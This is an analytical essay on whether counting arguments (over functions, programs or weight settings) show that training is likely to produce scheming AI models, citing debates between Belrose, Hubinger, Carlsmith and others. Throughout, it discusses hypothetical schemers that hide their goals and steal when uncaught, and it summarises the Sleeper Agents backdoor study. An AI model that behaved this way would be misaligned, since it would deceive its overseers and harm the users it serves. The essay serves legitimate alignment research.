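If they are right, a function contains everything that matters about a goal, provided that the table includes every possible input. This proviso matters for a schemer that would steal if it had the chance but never gets one. Its function over all possible inputs still differs from the aligned model's, because the table lists "steal" as its output for an input that nobody ever supplies. The two functions are identical over the inputs that the model actually receives, so a count that covers only training and ordinary use would treat the schemer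 and the aligned model as the same function.

An extremely cautious schemer might have the aligned function even over all possible inputs. For example, a model might be willing to steal only once it is certain that nobody can catch it, while no input could ever make it certain. It behaves well in order to protect a hidden goal, so it is a schemer by the usual definition, but it gives the same outputs as an honest model on every input. Belrose and Pope could reply that such a model is harmless, which is true as long as its weights stay the same. But the effect of a training step depends on the weights as well as the outputs, so two networks with the same function can respond differently to the same update. Further training might make the schemer less cautious but leave the honest model honest.

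Counting functions can also lead us to classify a model as a schemer when it isn't one. A model might take the money at all ten chances because it has a habit of copying credentials whenever no reviewer's name appears in the conversation. It has no long-term goal and is not hiding anything, but it can have exactly the same function as a schemer. Scheming depends partly on why a model behaves as it does, so no count of functions can identify schemers exactly.

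### Whether the count is well defined

Hubinger objected that function counts are not in general well defined. Belrose replied that she was listing functions over a finite set of whole numbers, and asked whether he thought the set of functions on the numbers from 1 to 10,000 was not well defined. She is clearly right about the addition problem, because its table has 100 million rows with 19,999 possible entries in each, so the number of functions is finite and each can have an equal share.

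If inputs or outputs can be any real number, as in the usual mathematical description of a neural network, there are infinitely many functions. No probability distribution can give equal shares to an endless list of functions, because equal positive shares, however small, add up to more than 1, and shares of zero add up to zero. A measure can still give sizes to sets of functions without giving any single function a positive size, but several reasonable measures may disagree.

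The forum post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone picks a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If one chooses the two endpoints at random on the circle, the chance is 1/3.
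- If one chooses a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the chance is 1/2.
- If one chooses the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

Each method gives equal probability to something, and none is more correct than the others until somebody specifies how the chord was chosen. In the discussion of the post, a commenter argued that this doesn't help much with AI, because friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of almost any space of possibilities unless somebody built very specific information into it. The post's author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". For functions, the commenter's observation is true but proves little, because functions that add correctly are also a tiny fraction of the possible functions, and networks learn addition from a few hundred examples.

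Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, tried to answer Hubinger's objection by defining the set of all functions from lists of n numbers to lists of m numbers that give the correct label to every input in the training data. He said that a network's weights could describe the set's members, and he considered this enough for a well-defined counting argument. His definition determines which functions belong to the set, but calculating how large the scheming part is also requires a measure. If the measure comes from the weights, functions that many weight settings produce get larger shares, so the result is no longer a plain count of functions.

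Turner also pointed to a sentence in the essay that refers only to "representable functions", meaning those that some setting of the network's weights can compute. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher in the discussion, agreed that the count is valid with this restriction, although he called it an "extremely cursed" way to formalise the argument. He was less sure that the count is valid without the restriction, but thought a sound uniform measure might exist even then.

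The restriction works because computers store weights with limited precision. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 weight settings, or about 10^9,600,000, and it can't represent more functions than that. This number is finite, so equal shares are possible. But it is far smaller than the 10^430,096,561 functions that fit the addition data, so the network can't represent most of them. The restriction also makes the count depend on the network's size and design. A larger network can represent more functions, and the proportion of schemers among them might be different.

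Networks can represent functions that fit their training data but fail on new inputs. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on the training data and deliberately badly on other data. These networks had nearly perfect training scores but did no better than chance on new inputs. If networks could represent only sensible functions, giving each representable function an equal share would predict that networks learn well. The experiment rules out that assumption, but it doesn't show what proportion of representable functions fail on new inputs.

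Another way to handle infinitely many inputs is to choose each input's output independently and uniformly at random from a finite set. This defines a probability measure, which gives the chance of any particular set of answers to finitely many inputs. But a competent model has to answer infinitely many ordinary requests well, and the chance of that is zero. The aligned function and the set of all scheming functions would therefore both have measure zero, so the ratio between them would be undefined.

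### Why Belrose prefers this count and Hubinger rejects it

Belrose called this the strongest reading because, with functions, it is at least clear why someone might think there are more schemers. One can list the chances to steal and multiply the options, as in the example above. She said that "more weight settings produce schemers" would be a substantive empirical claim that "could easily turn out to be false", and asked where the argument for it was.

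Hubinger rejected function counts mainly because they fail what he argued is the most basic requirement for a theory of what training produces, which is to predict that networks generalise. Giving every function an equal share predicts that they won't. This objection applies whether or not function counts are well defined. In his view, the addition example is a reason not to count functions, but not evidence against counts that use a better measure. Greenblatt thought that earlier arguments for scheming couldn't have been about functions, since they used the terms "bits" and "complexity". Belrose answered that those sounded like arguments about simplicity, not counting.

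Turner agreed with much of Belrose and Pope's criticism, but he thought the error was specifically to count functions instead of the weight settings that produce them. He thought an earlier draft of the essay had made this clearer. Belrose disagreed with his diagnosis. She thought the mistake was to assume equal probabilities without evidence, whatever is being counted.

The addition example supports Turner's narrower diagnosis better than Belrose's general one, because it tests only one way of assigning equal shares. But Belrose's demand for an argument still applies. If the functions behind schemers have fewer weight settings than the aligned function, the large majority that schemers have in the function count could disappear. Hubinger said he would be happy to run a counting argument over a network's actual weights, but he didn't think anyone understood them well enough to do so effectively.

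## Counting programs: why simple behaviour has many programs

In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger set an exercise about a learner whose training data are a few points on a straight line. He asked readers to find the faulty step in this argument:

1. The learner can either learn the line or memorise the points.
2. There is only one way to implement a line.
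3. There are many ways to memorise the points, because a memoriser can give any answer elsewhere.
4. Since there are more ways to memorise, memorisers have the larger total measure.
5. So the learner will memorise.

Belrose and Pope's essay would put the error in step 4, but Hubinger puts it in step 2. The line is a single function, but a huge number of programs compute it. One program multiplies by the slope, another adds the slope repeatedly, and comments (notes in the code that the computer skips) can lengthen either one. A program that memorises the points has less room for comments because its list of points takes up space.

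### A one-megabyte file

Another commenter gave a numerical example, treating a network with one megabyte of memory as a file of computer code exactly one megabyte, or 8 million bits, long. If a lookup table of the training data takes up half of the file, the other 4 million bits can have any value, so 2^4,000,000 different files contain the table. A simple rule that gives the same answers might need only one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. That leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2^7,992,000 files contain the rule. This is 2^3,992,000 times as many files as contain the table, a ratio with about 1.2 million digits.

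This is plain counting, since every file is the same length and gets the same share. If a behaviour needs L bits of an N-bit file, the other N − L bits are free, and its share of all the files is

2^(N − L) ÷ 2^N = 2^−L.

The size of the file cancels out. Each extra bit that a behaviour needs halves its share, however large the file is.

For the network that learned four-digit addition, this count does much better than the count of functions. Each of the 992 training answers is one of 19,999 numbers and so takes about 14.3 bits, which means a table of them needs about 14,000 bits. Code that adds two numbers takes a few hundred bits in an ordinary programming language. Adding therefore has more than 2^13,000 times as many files as the table. The typical function that fits the training data has no file, because its answers would fill 179 megabytes.

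### What it costs to fail outside training

As the commenter pointed out, it makes no difference in training whether the spare bits are comments or code that affects only inputs outside training. This seems to allow a program that adds correctly in training and does something else afterwards. Belrose and Pope use that possibility to parody arguments from simplicity. They write that an overfitting network can compute something very simple outside training, such as a constant, so a preference for simplicity ought to favour overfitting. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function seemed to him "intuitively pretty non-simple".

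The addition example shows how many bits the switch adds to a program. A program that adds on the 992 training problems and prints the same number for all the others has to recognise those 992. If the developers drew them at random from the 100 million possible problems, storing which ones they were takes about 18,000 bits. A program that fails less often can use a looser test. Failing on half of all problems while avoiding the 992 takes about 992 bits, because each training problem has an even chance of landing in the half where the program fails. Failing on 1% of problems takes only about 14 bits.

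So if every file is equally likely, a network should do well on most new inputs of the kind it trained on. The count gives much less assurance about rare inputs, and less still about inputs that could not have come up in training. The coding assistant's chances to steal never came up in training, so a schemer needs only a way to recognise a real chance, not a list of training examples on which to behave well. A good planner might work out how to recognise one without any extra code. The commenter made the same point about nonsense outputs, arguing that if the boundary between training and use is simple to describe, there is no strong counting argument against a program that changes its behaviour there.

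Hubinger goes further and says that the absence of overfitting is the whole reason to expect scheming. It shows that training favours simple patterns, and he thinks scheming is a simple strategy that explains a lot of data. Carlsmith asked Belrose and Pope which property explains why networks don't overfit and also counts against schemers. He argued that it can't simply be consistency between training and use, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but then we have to ask whether schemers are simpler.

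### Coin flips on an endless tape

The megabyte file has an idealised counterpart in which programs can be any length. A universal machine, a theoretical computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, reads an endless tape one bit at a time. A fair coin decides each bit. The machine prints an output and stops. The bits it has read by then are the program, and the bits after them can have any values without changing the output.

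Since the machine settles for itself where a program ends, no program is the beginning of a longer one. A particular program of length |p| comes up with probability 2^−|p|, the chance that |p| coin flips all come out right. The probability of an output x is the sum over all the programs that print it:

m(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, for every program p that prints x.

This is the universal prior, which grew out of Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. The output probabilities add up to at most 1, and the remainder is the probability that the machine runs forever.

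Hubinger uses the endless tape to explain why it is misleading to count only a program's possible endings. Suppose one complete program is 100 bits long. Another needs 200 bits for its core logic, followed by 50 bits that can be filled in any way, with each filling giving different behaviour on unseen inputs. Of the possible sequences for the tape's first 250 bits, 2^150 begin with the short program, because it leaves 150 bits free, and only 2^50 begin with the long program's core logic. The short program is therefore 2^100 times as likely to come up as all the long versions combined, even though there are 2^50 long versions and only one short program.

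The length of the shortest program that prints x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). That program alone contributes 2^−K(x) to the sum, so m(x) is at least that large. Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that it is not much larger. His coding theorem states that, for some constant c that is the same for every output,

2^−K(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ 2^c × 2^−K(x).

An output with many programs must also have a short one. If 1,024 different 50-bit programs print the same thing, their combined probability is 2^−40, and the theorem guarantees a program of 40 bits, give or take the constant.

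The proof builds the short program:

1. Run all possible programs in parallel, a few steps at a time. Whenever one of them prints x and stops, add its probability to a running total for x. The total approaches m(x) from below.
2. Each time the total for x exceeds a higher power of one half, find the highest it has exceeded, 1/2^k, and give x a new codeword of k + 1 bits.
3. Add up 2^−length over x's codewords. The lengths are all different, so the sum comes to less than m(x), and the sum over all outputs is below 1. By a standard result about codes, Kraft's inequality, one can then choose the codewords so that none is the beginning of another, even though the requests arrive one at a time.
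4. Write a decoder that repeats this whole process until it finds the output belonging to a given codeword. The shortest codeword for x has at most 2 bits more than −log₂ m(x), and the decoder adds a fixed number of bits that doesn't depend on x.

The decoder followed by the codeword is a program for x, and its length exceeds −log₂ m(x) by no more than a constant.

### Functions with endless tables

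The theorem is about finite outputs. It covers the addition function, because a program can print all 100 million answers in a fixed order and stop. It does not cover a function with infinitely many inputs, because a program that prints all the answers never finishes.

Robert Solovay studied programs of this kind in the 1970s. He looked at sets whose members a program can list one after another, perhaps for ever, such as a function's table of input-output pairs. He proved that if a random program lists a given set with probability 2^−k, then some program of 3k bits, plus a much smaller correction, also lists it. In 2007 Nikolai Vereshchagin reduced the factor from three to two for finite sets, where the program must list every member but need not indicate that it has finished.

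These guarantees are looser than Levin's. A function with a total probability of 2^−100 must have a program of roughly 300 bits, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a shorter one. If 300 bits were the minimum, the shortest program would contribute only 2^−300, and nearly all of the function's probability would come from its many longer programs. So for whole functions, the length of the shortest program is not a perfect substitute for a count of programs. Nothing suggests that the aligned function or a typical schemer's function is such an extreme case, but the mathematics doesn't rule it out.

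### A limit on what a long list of goals can add

The universal prior changes the original argument that schemers can have almost any goal. Suppose every high-scoring version of the coding assistant shares the same reasoning engine, which takes E bits. An aligned solution needs a further a bits to specify the goal its trainers intended. A schemer needs s bits for whatever makes it hide its goal and wait, and then L(g) bits to specify its own goal, g. Since no goal's description is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^−L(g) over all goals is at most 1, even if there are infinitely many. So

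odds of a schemer = 2^−(E + s) × Σ 2^−L(g) ÷ 2^−(E + a) ≤ 2^(a − s).

If the trainers' goal takes 20 bits and the machinery for scheming takes 5, the odds are at most about 33,000 to one in favour of schemers. If the machinery takes 35 bits, the odds are at least about 33,000 to one against them. Adding a trillion more goals that schemers could have doesn't change either limit, because those goals share a fixed amount of probability. The limits depend only on how many bits the scheming machinery and the trainers' goal take.

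This also explains the ratio in the equal-shares count of goals. With 2^50 concepts and a 50-bit number for each, naming the trainers' goal takes 50 bits, the same as naming gold coins or stamps. That count supposed that only one concept in a thousand makes a scheming goal, which lowers the schemers' share by about 10 bits, and that two goals let a model score well without scheming, which raises the non-schemers' share by one bit. Schemers are still ahead by about 39 bits, or roughly 560 billion to one. If the list doubles, every number needs 51 bits. The schemers' total share stays the same, but the share of the trainers' goal halves. A longer list therefore helps schemers only because the trainers' goal takes more bits to name. If that goal has a short name that doesn't depend on the length of the list, this effect disappears.

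The 1/k weights for Carlsmith's numbered database add up to about 35 over 2^50 entries, and the total keeps growing, though very slowly, as the list gets longer. This happens because log₂ k bits are enough to write down the number k but not to mark where it ends. A code that marks the end needs somewhat more bits, which keeps the total below 1.

### A goal left blank

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same argument. Many more programs contain "The goal is AARDVARK", "The goal is ABACUS" and so on than contain "The goal is HELPFULNESS". Equivalently, "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness". A program that stops at "is" could take its goal from whatever leftover bits come next in the computer's memory.

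Suppose those 16 bits select one of 65,536 concepts. A helpful program must have the right 16 bits, while a program with the blank left open can have any. Counting gives 65,535 other goals for each helpful one. Comparing program lengths gives a 16-bit difference, or a factor of 65,536, which agrees with the count because both calculations are based on the same bits.

Byrnes was answering a critic who expected training to favour the simplest goal. He pointed out that "pick the goal randomly at initialization" is itself a simple instruction. He added that if training did find the single simplest goal, perhaps something like blackness, that goal would be badly misaligned too. His argument works only if nearly every way of filling the blank for the goal gives a goal worth scheming for. This is plausible if the blank holds a pointer to one of the model's concepts, but if it holds text, random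 letters will almost never spell a goal. The blank must also stay open while training adjusts everything around it, but gradient descent may put something useful there before the model can scheme.

Hubinger's formal version, in his first comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, uses the same idea. Every model has an n-bit world model, an m-bit search procedure and an objective, and an honest model and a schemer differ only in the objective. The simplest aligned objective takes a bits. Restricting the objective to something long-term takes l bits, and fully specifying the simplest long-term objective takes b more. Hubinger assumes that a is smaller than l + b, which seems to favour alignment because it makes the simplest aligned objective shorter than the simplest deceptive one. But he also assumes that l is smaller than a.

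With a = 20, l = 12 and b = 16, the simplest deceptive objective takes 28 bits, so it is 256 times less likely than the aligned one. But any of the 65,536 possible settings of the last 16 bits will do, so schemers as a group have probability 2^−12, against 2^−20 for the aligned objective. That makes them 256 times as likely. Hubinger later endorsed Greenblatt's rewording of this step as equivalent to his own, and added that he would guess the aligned objective is probably longer than even the simplest deceptive one.

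On a universal machine, b can't be very large. If any filling gives a long-term objective, then so does a filling of all zeros, and a short instruction can produce a thousand zeros. A schemer with a 1,000-bit filling can therefore be written in l plus perhaps a few dozen bits, rather than l + 1,000. The simplest schemer is then almost as probable as all the schemers together, so counting the rest adds little to the argument from simplicity. The count can add a lot only if a fixed format requires the goal to be written out bit by bit, as it might be in a network with a set of weights reserved for its goal.

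A commenter objected that Hubinger had allowed only one objective that is not long-term and still scores well enough. A world model might contain many things that nearly always accompany reward, and any of them could serve as the objective. A thousand such objectives, each *a* bits long, have about the same combined weight as one that is 10 bits shorter, which would change the ratio in the example from 256:1 to about 1:4. The commenter accepted that extra objectives make only a constant difference and that the same is true for schemers. Hubinger agreed with the objection and said he had chosen the simplest possible model to show that the reasoning was valid. He compared the mathematics to a proof checker, which can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions are true.

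The main assumption is that l is smaller than a. For a model that already understands its trainers, a is the length of a pointer to a concept it already has, and l is the length of whatever makes a goal long-term. Both might be only a few bits, and nobody has measured either.

### Is this counting, and is it indifference?

Turner suspected that Hubinger had made a simplicity argument "without any counting involved", as did Belrose. The coding theorem makes this distinction less important, because for a finite output, having a short program and having many programs are equivalent up to a constant. Another commenter noted that simplicity concerns how many programs meet a set of requirements, and that a function is simpler when more programs compute it. In Hubinger's example, comparing the lengths of the simplest programs isn't enough, because the schemers together outweigh the aligned solution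 even though each of them is longer.

A counting argument that weights programs by length assumes something about what training favours, so its defenders cannot appeal only to ignorance. They need evidence that training resembles this weighting.

Belrose also denied that the universal prior applies the principle of indifference. She pointed out that no probability distribution can give every infinite string of bits the same positive probability, and that favouring short programs exponentially is a substantive assumption. Hubinger answered that each new bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this. Belrose replied that she knew the derivation but still wouldn't call the result indifference.

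Both are right about the mathematics. Each infinite string has probability zero, but every group of strings that share their first 12 bits has the same probability, 2^−12. So the prior is uniform over strings of bits but far from uniform over programs or functions. As with Bertrand's random chord, the choice of what to treat equally matters, and treating bits on a tape equally is one choice among many. The best reason for choosing it is that it predicts that learners will generalise, which treating functions equally does not.

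### The choice of machine

The universal prior depends on the choice of universal machine. One machine can imitate another by first reading a translator program of some fixed length c, so their values of K(x) differ by at most a constant. But c can be large. An interpreter for one ordinary programming language, written in another, usually takes many thousands of bits, while the dispute about scheming is over the difference between a and s or l, which may be a few dozen bits at most. Someone could design a universal machine on which the aligned assistant is a two-bit program, or one on which a schemer is.

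A successful schemer and an aligned solution give the same outputs throughout training, so the data don't change the relative odds that the choice of machine gives them at the start. Researchers usually answer that this choice matters less as data accumulate, because programs that make wrong predictions drop out, but that answer fails for two programs that make the same predictions.

Hubinger proposes looking for the universal prior that generalises as machine learning does. This helps rule out priors based on absurd universal machines, but the evidence comes from tests that a schemer would also pass. Two machines could agree on every such test and still differ by 50 bits in the complexity they assign to schemers.

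The length of a goal's description also depends on the language used. A commenter objected to arguments that a network trained purely to predict text has a simple goal. Taken at face value, these arguments would imply that a model trained on every page linked from a Reddit post with more than three upvotes is much less likely to scheme than one trained on the messy mixture that companies actually use. The commenter found this very implausible and argued that a goal's simplicity should be judged in the model's own concepts, where a close stand-in for reward may be just as simple. Carlsmith also finds discussions of simplicity "often problematically vague". Besides code length in some programming language, he considers a looser notion based on how many of a network's parameters an algorithm uses, which doesn't need a universal machine.

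### Programs that take too long

The universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs. A 200-bit program that needs a billion years gets more weight than a 210-bit program that needs a second. Researchers who want a more realistic rule use a speed prior, which also penalises running time. A common version, which also goes back to Levin, adds one bit to a program's effective length for every doubling of its running time.

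Scheming takes extra computation, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, and check whether it is time to act. Byrnes agrees that this is evidence against scheming, but says it might be "infinitesimal". He has a point if the penalty is one bit for each doubling of computation time. A schemer that takes twice as long as an honest model over every answer then loses one bit, and one that takes ten times as long loses only 3.3. Schemers lead by 8 bits in Hubinger's numerical example, so they would still be ahead after either penalty.

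A circuit prior can lead to a very different result. It gives more weight to models that smaller circuits can compute, where a circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logic gates with no loops. A program can run the same few lines a thousand times, but a circuit needs new gates for each repetition. If each gate adds a bit to the penalty, a thousand gates of extra reasoning add a thousand bits, far more than a shorter goal could save. The aligned model also incurs some of this penalty, because it too has to work out what its trainers want. Hubinger once thought that a circuit prior might rule out deceptive models, but he no longer does. Belrose thinks Hubinger is very likely wrong that the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive.

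Carlsmith thinks a schemer's extra reasoning matters more than any simplicity gained from a simpler goal. He is probably right under a circuit prior, but probably wrong under a one-bit-per-doubling rule unless the gain is very small. The critic Byrnes was answering conceded having tacitly assumed that deep networks behave more like a speed prior than like the universal prior.

Hubinger thinks that training favours fast algorithms less strongly in larger networks. A larger network can represent algorithms that need more computation, so the preference for simplicity applies to a larger set. He also uses this to explain why larger networks generalise better. If he is right, the extra computation a schemer needs for its reasoning should count against it less as models grow.

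In support, he cites *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which he and his colleagues trained language models to behave badly when they met a certain trigger. Some of the models also reasoned deceptively in writing before they answered. Ordinary safety training removed the hidden behaviour from small models but not from large ones, whose written reasoning stayed deceptive. That is some evidence that training doesn't reliably remove deceptive reasoning just because it uses computation. A critic in the discussion replied that researchers had trained the behaviour in, and that deception arising as a means to a model's own goal might be much easier or harder to remove. The experiment also started with the deceptive reasoning in place, so it can't show how often training would produce it.

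### From programs to networks

Belrose's most basic objection is that gradient descent adjusts the numbers in a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed from the start, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. In her view, this makes the universal, speed and circuit priors all irrelevant. She said she might agree that training could lead to scheming if it followed the universal prior, but she regards this as a reason to reject the prior as a model of machine learning. She and Pope trace the literature on scheming to Paul Christiano's speculation that hostile intelligences could arise inside Solomonoff's method of prediction. A critic replied that worries about scheming are older than that, and that arguments about machine learning never rely on Christiano's scenario, which involves a program that simulates a whole world in which life evolves.

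Hubinger said that restricting the count to algorithms of a fixed size was trivially easy and that he usually did it. Belrose asked for an example, and the megabyte file is one. All the files have the same length, but a behaviour that needs L bits still gets a share of 2^−L. So a fixed size doesn't remove the preference for short programs, as long as the unused bits can take any value. A fixed running time doesn't remove it either, although it excludes any program that can't finish in time.

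The program in the file is written down, but it is harder to say which program a network is running. Belrose suspected that Hubinger believes there are objective facts about which algorithm a network implements, separate from both its weights and its function, and she rejects that view. One possible reason to reject it comes from the language models that subtract using many overlapping rules. An observer could describe those rules as one program or as dozens, and these descriptions would have different lengths.

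Someone who counts programs could avoid this problem by treating the weights as the file. The megabyte calculation would then carry over if a network had something that worked like comments. But a computer skips comments, whereas a network uses all its weights in its arithmetic, so most of the weights would have to be free to change without altering the outputs.

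## Counting weight settings

Gradient descent changes a model's goals, habits, function and program only by changing its weights. Weight settings are therefore closer to what training works on than anything else one might count. Examining them also shows whether a network has anything like the comments in a computer file, which can vary without changing what the program does.

### Swapping, flipping and rescaling units

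A network has layers of hidden units between its input and its output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its incoming weights, adds them up, applies a fixed curve to the total, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. If two units in the same layer swap places, each keeping its incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order, so the network's outputs stay the same for every input. Zhao (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, calls any change to the weights that doesn't change the function the network computes a symmetry, and attributes much of the redundancy in networks' weights to symmetries.

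A layer of ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, all of which give the same function if each unit keeps its weights. In networks that use the tanh curve, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to choose which of the ten units to flip. *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011) gives the total for a layer of N units as 2^N × N!, which for ten units is 3,715,891,200 weight settings with the same function.

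Even a tiny aligned network therefore has billions of equivalents, whereas Hubinger's analogy compares the aligned model to Christ, of whom there is only one. For this reason, a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay called the claim that there is only one aligned model "straightforwardly wrong in practice".

Many modern networks use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU units allow rescaling instead of sign flips. Multiplying all the weights into a unit by any positive number α and dividing all the weights out of it by α doesn't change the network's output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives this from the fact that scaling the unit's input by α scales its output by α. Each unit therefore gives a continuous range of equivalent settings.

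### Which copies affect the odds

The billions of copies created by reordering units and flipping signs don't raise the aligned share of weight settings if each schemer has just as many copies. Suppose that, without counting these copies, five weight settings are aligned and 20 are schemers. In a network with one layer of ten tanh units, counting the copies gives about 18.6 billion aligned settings and 74.3 billion schemers. Schemers make up 80% either way, because the same factor multiplies both groups.

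The odds change only if one kind of solution leaves more of the weights free than the other. If a solution doesn't need a particular unit, that unit's outgoing weights can be zero, and its incoming weights can then take any values. If each of the ten units has 20 incoming weights and each weight can take 256 values, that gives 256^20, or 2^160, combinations for each unneeded unit. If an aligned solution needs seven units and a schemer needs eight because of its extra reasoning, the aligned solution has roughly 2^160 times as many weight settings. If the schemer instead needs one unit fewer than the aligned solution because its goal is simpler, the schemer has the advantage.

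The spare unit's incoming weights, like comments in a program, can change without affecting the output. Few weights in a real network are completely free, but many can change somewhat before the outputs change noticeably. Counting weight settings therefore requires measuring the volume each solution occupies in a space with millions or trillions of dimensions.

### Plain volume or the starting distribution

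Plain volume, which treats every equal-sized region of weight space alike, doesn't work as a measure of room for many networks, because some solutions have infinite volume. This happens when ReLU units can be rescaled or when some weights never matter. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. Several pixels are never used in the test images, so the weights attached to them can grow without limit. If the aligned solution and the schemer both have infinite volume, plain volume can't be used to compare them.

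Counting only the weight settings that a computer can store gives a finite total, but that total is not proportional to volume. The common 32-bit format has about 8.4 million numbers between 0.001 and 0.002 and the same number between 1 and 2, although the second interval is a thousand times as wide. A literal count would therefore favour solutions with small weights.

The other main candidate is the distribution from which the software draws the starting weights, often a bell curve centred on zero. Its total size is 1, so no set of weight settings can have infinite size. Swapping units and flipping signs still cancel out of a comparison, because neither changes how large the weights are. Rescaling doesn't cancel as neatly, because a setting with very large weights is unlikely to be drawn, even if it computes the same function as a setting with moderate weights.

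Belrose accepts this measure but doesn't consider its use a counting argument, because it relies on the actual distribution of the starting weights and so doesn't appeal to the principle of indifference. She allows that the difference might be about terminology.

She is right about the starting weights, but a trained network no longer has them. To say anything about schemers, one has to assume that training ends at each kind of solution as often as a random draw would, if one kept only the draws that score well:

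probability of a kind of model = size of the settings of that kind that score well ÷ size of all the settings that score well,

where the starting distribution determines the sizes. Researchers call a version of this assumption the volume hypothesis. It doesn't rest on ignorance, but it is a claim about gradient descent that could be false, and several groups have tested it.

### Drawing networks at random

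In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied which functions a network computes when its weights are random, before any training. Their network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and a single output of 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, one output per input. That gives 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38), and the network could express almost all of them.

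They drew up to ten billion weight settings and recorded which function each one computed. Some functions came up many times, whereas if every function had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The probabilities followed a simple curve, with the most common function at about 1% and the hundredth most common at about 0.01%. If the curve continues to the rarest functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can show only the first ten or so. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

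The common functions were all simple, meaning that a compression method could shorten their lists of outputs. This resembles the coding theorem, which links an output's total probability to its shortest program, but the result that Valle Pérez and colleagues apply to networks is weaker. It sets only an upper limit on a function's probability, and that limit falls as the function gets more complicated. A simple function can be much less probable than its limit allows, so showing that a schemer's function is simpler than the aligned one wouldn't show that more weight settings produce it.

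### How closely trained networks match random ones

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether training keeps this preference. They trained the same network a million times from different starting weights. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each run stopped as soon as the network got every training image right. They then recorded its answers on 100 new images and treated each pattern of answers as a function, giving 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions.

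For comparison, the researchers needed random networks that also got all 10,000 training images right. Finding them by drawing weights at random would take far too long, so the researchers sampled a million functions from a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the results in both samples. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random ones. On average, the trained networks got 1.88% of the new images wrong, against 1.61% for the random ones.

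This agreement is impressive given how many functions were possible, but it is too loose to settle the question of scheming. For the common functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. If schemers and aligned models were equally common among random networks, a tenfold preference in training for one or the other would make the chance of a schemer 91% or 9%. Also, 100 ordinary images can't distinguish the two kinds of model, because both would label them correctly.

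Later studies found that the agreement depends on the network and the amount of data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe two studies that seemed to conflict. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and found that these networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used much more data and a method from physics, and found that typical well-fitting weight settings often did as well as carefully trained networks, or better.

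Pakman and colleagues tried intermediate training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each of which could only be +1 or −1. Checking all 2^76,000 or more settings is impossible, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and tends to avoid combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. They estimated how many settings have each combination from how strongly the walk had to avoid it in order to visit all combinations about equally often. The advantage of gradient descent over random drawing generally shrank as the number of training images grew.

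The network's shape also matters. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) studies a simplified problem in which a network reconstructs a table of numbers from some of its entries. It proves that randomly drawn solutions generalise worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. Large language models are both wide and deep, so the proof doesn't show how well random drawing would approximate their training.

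### The room around one trained network

Drawing weights at random is impractical for larger networks, so Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and study the region of nearby weight settings that behave almost the same. They move the weights in a random direction until the outputs differ from the original's by more than a small threshold, and record the distance. They repeat this in many directions to estimate the region's size, measured as its probability under the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn.

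For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated chance of drawing a network from this region at random is 1 in 10^360,000,000. The estimated chance falls during training, as one would expect if the weights have to be more exact as the model learns more.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. One was trained normally, and the other was "poisoned", or trained to fail on a separate set of images, as Goldstein and colleagues' networks were. The poisoned network occupied a smaller region, even when they measured the regions using only training images on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. They hope that such estimates can eventually help detect scheming, and this experiment resembles that task, since a schemer also looks normal in training and behaves differently elsewhere.

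But a poisoned classifier has to store many failures on ordinary images, whereas a schemer might need only a few dozen bits more than an aligned model, or fewer. The errors in the estimates are far larger than that difference. Scherlis and Belrose report that the simplest version of their method usually gives a probability that is millions of orders of magnitude too small. Testing the flatter directions more often improved the estimates, but they say it is still unclear how close these are to the truth. The method also measures only the region reachable in straight lines from one network, so it misses any other regions with the same behaviour.

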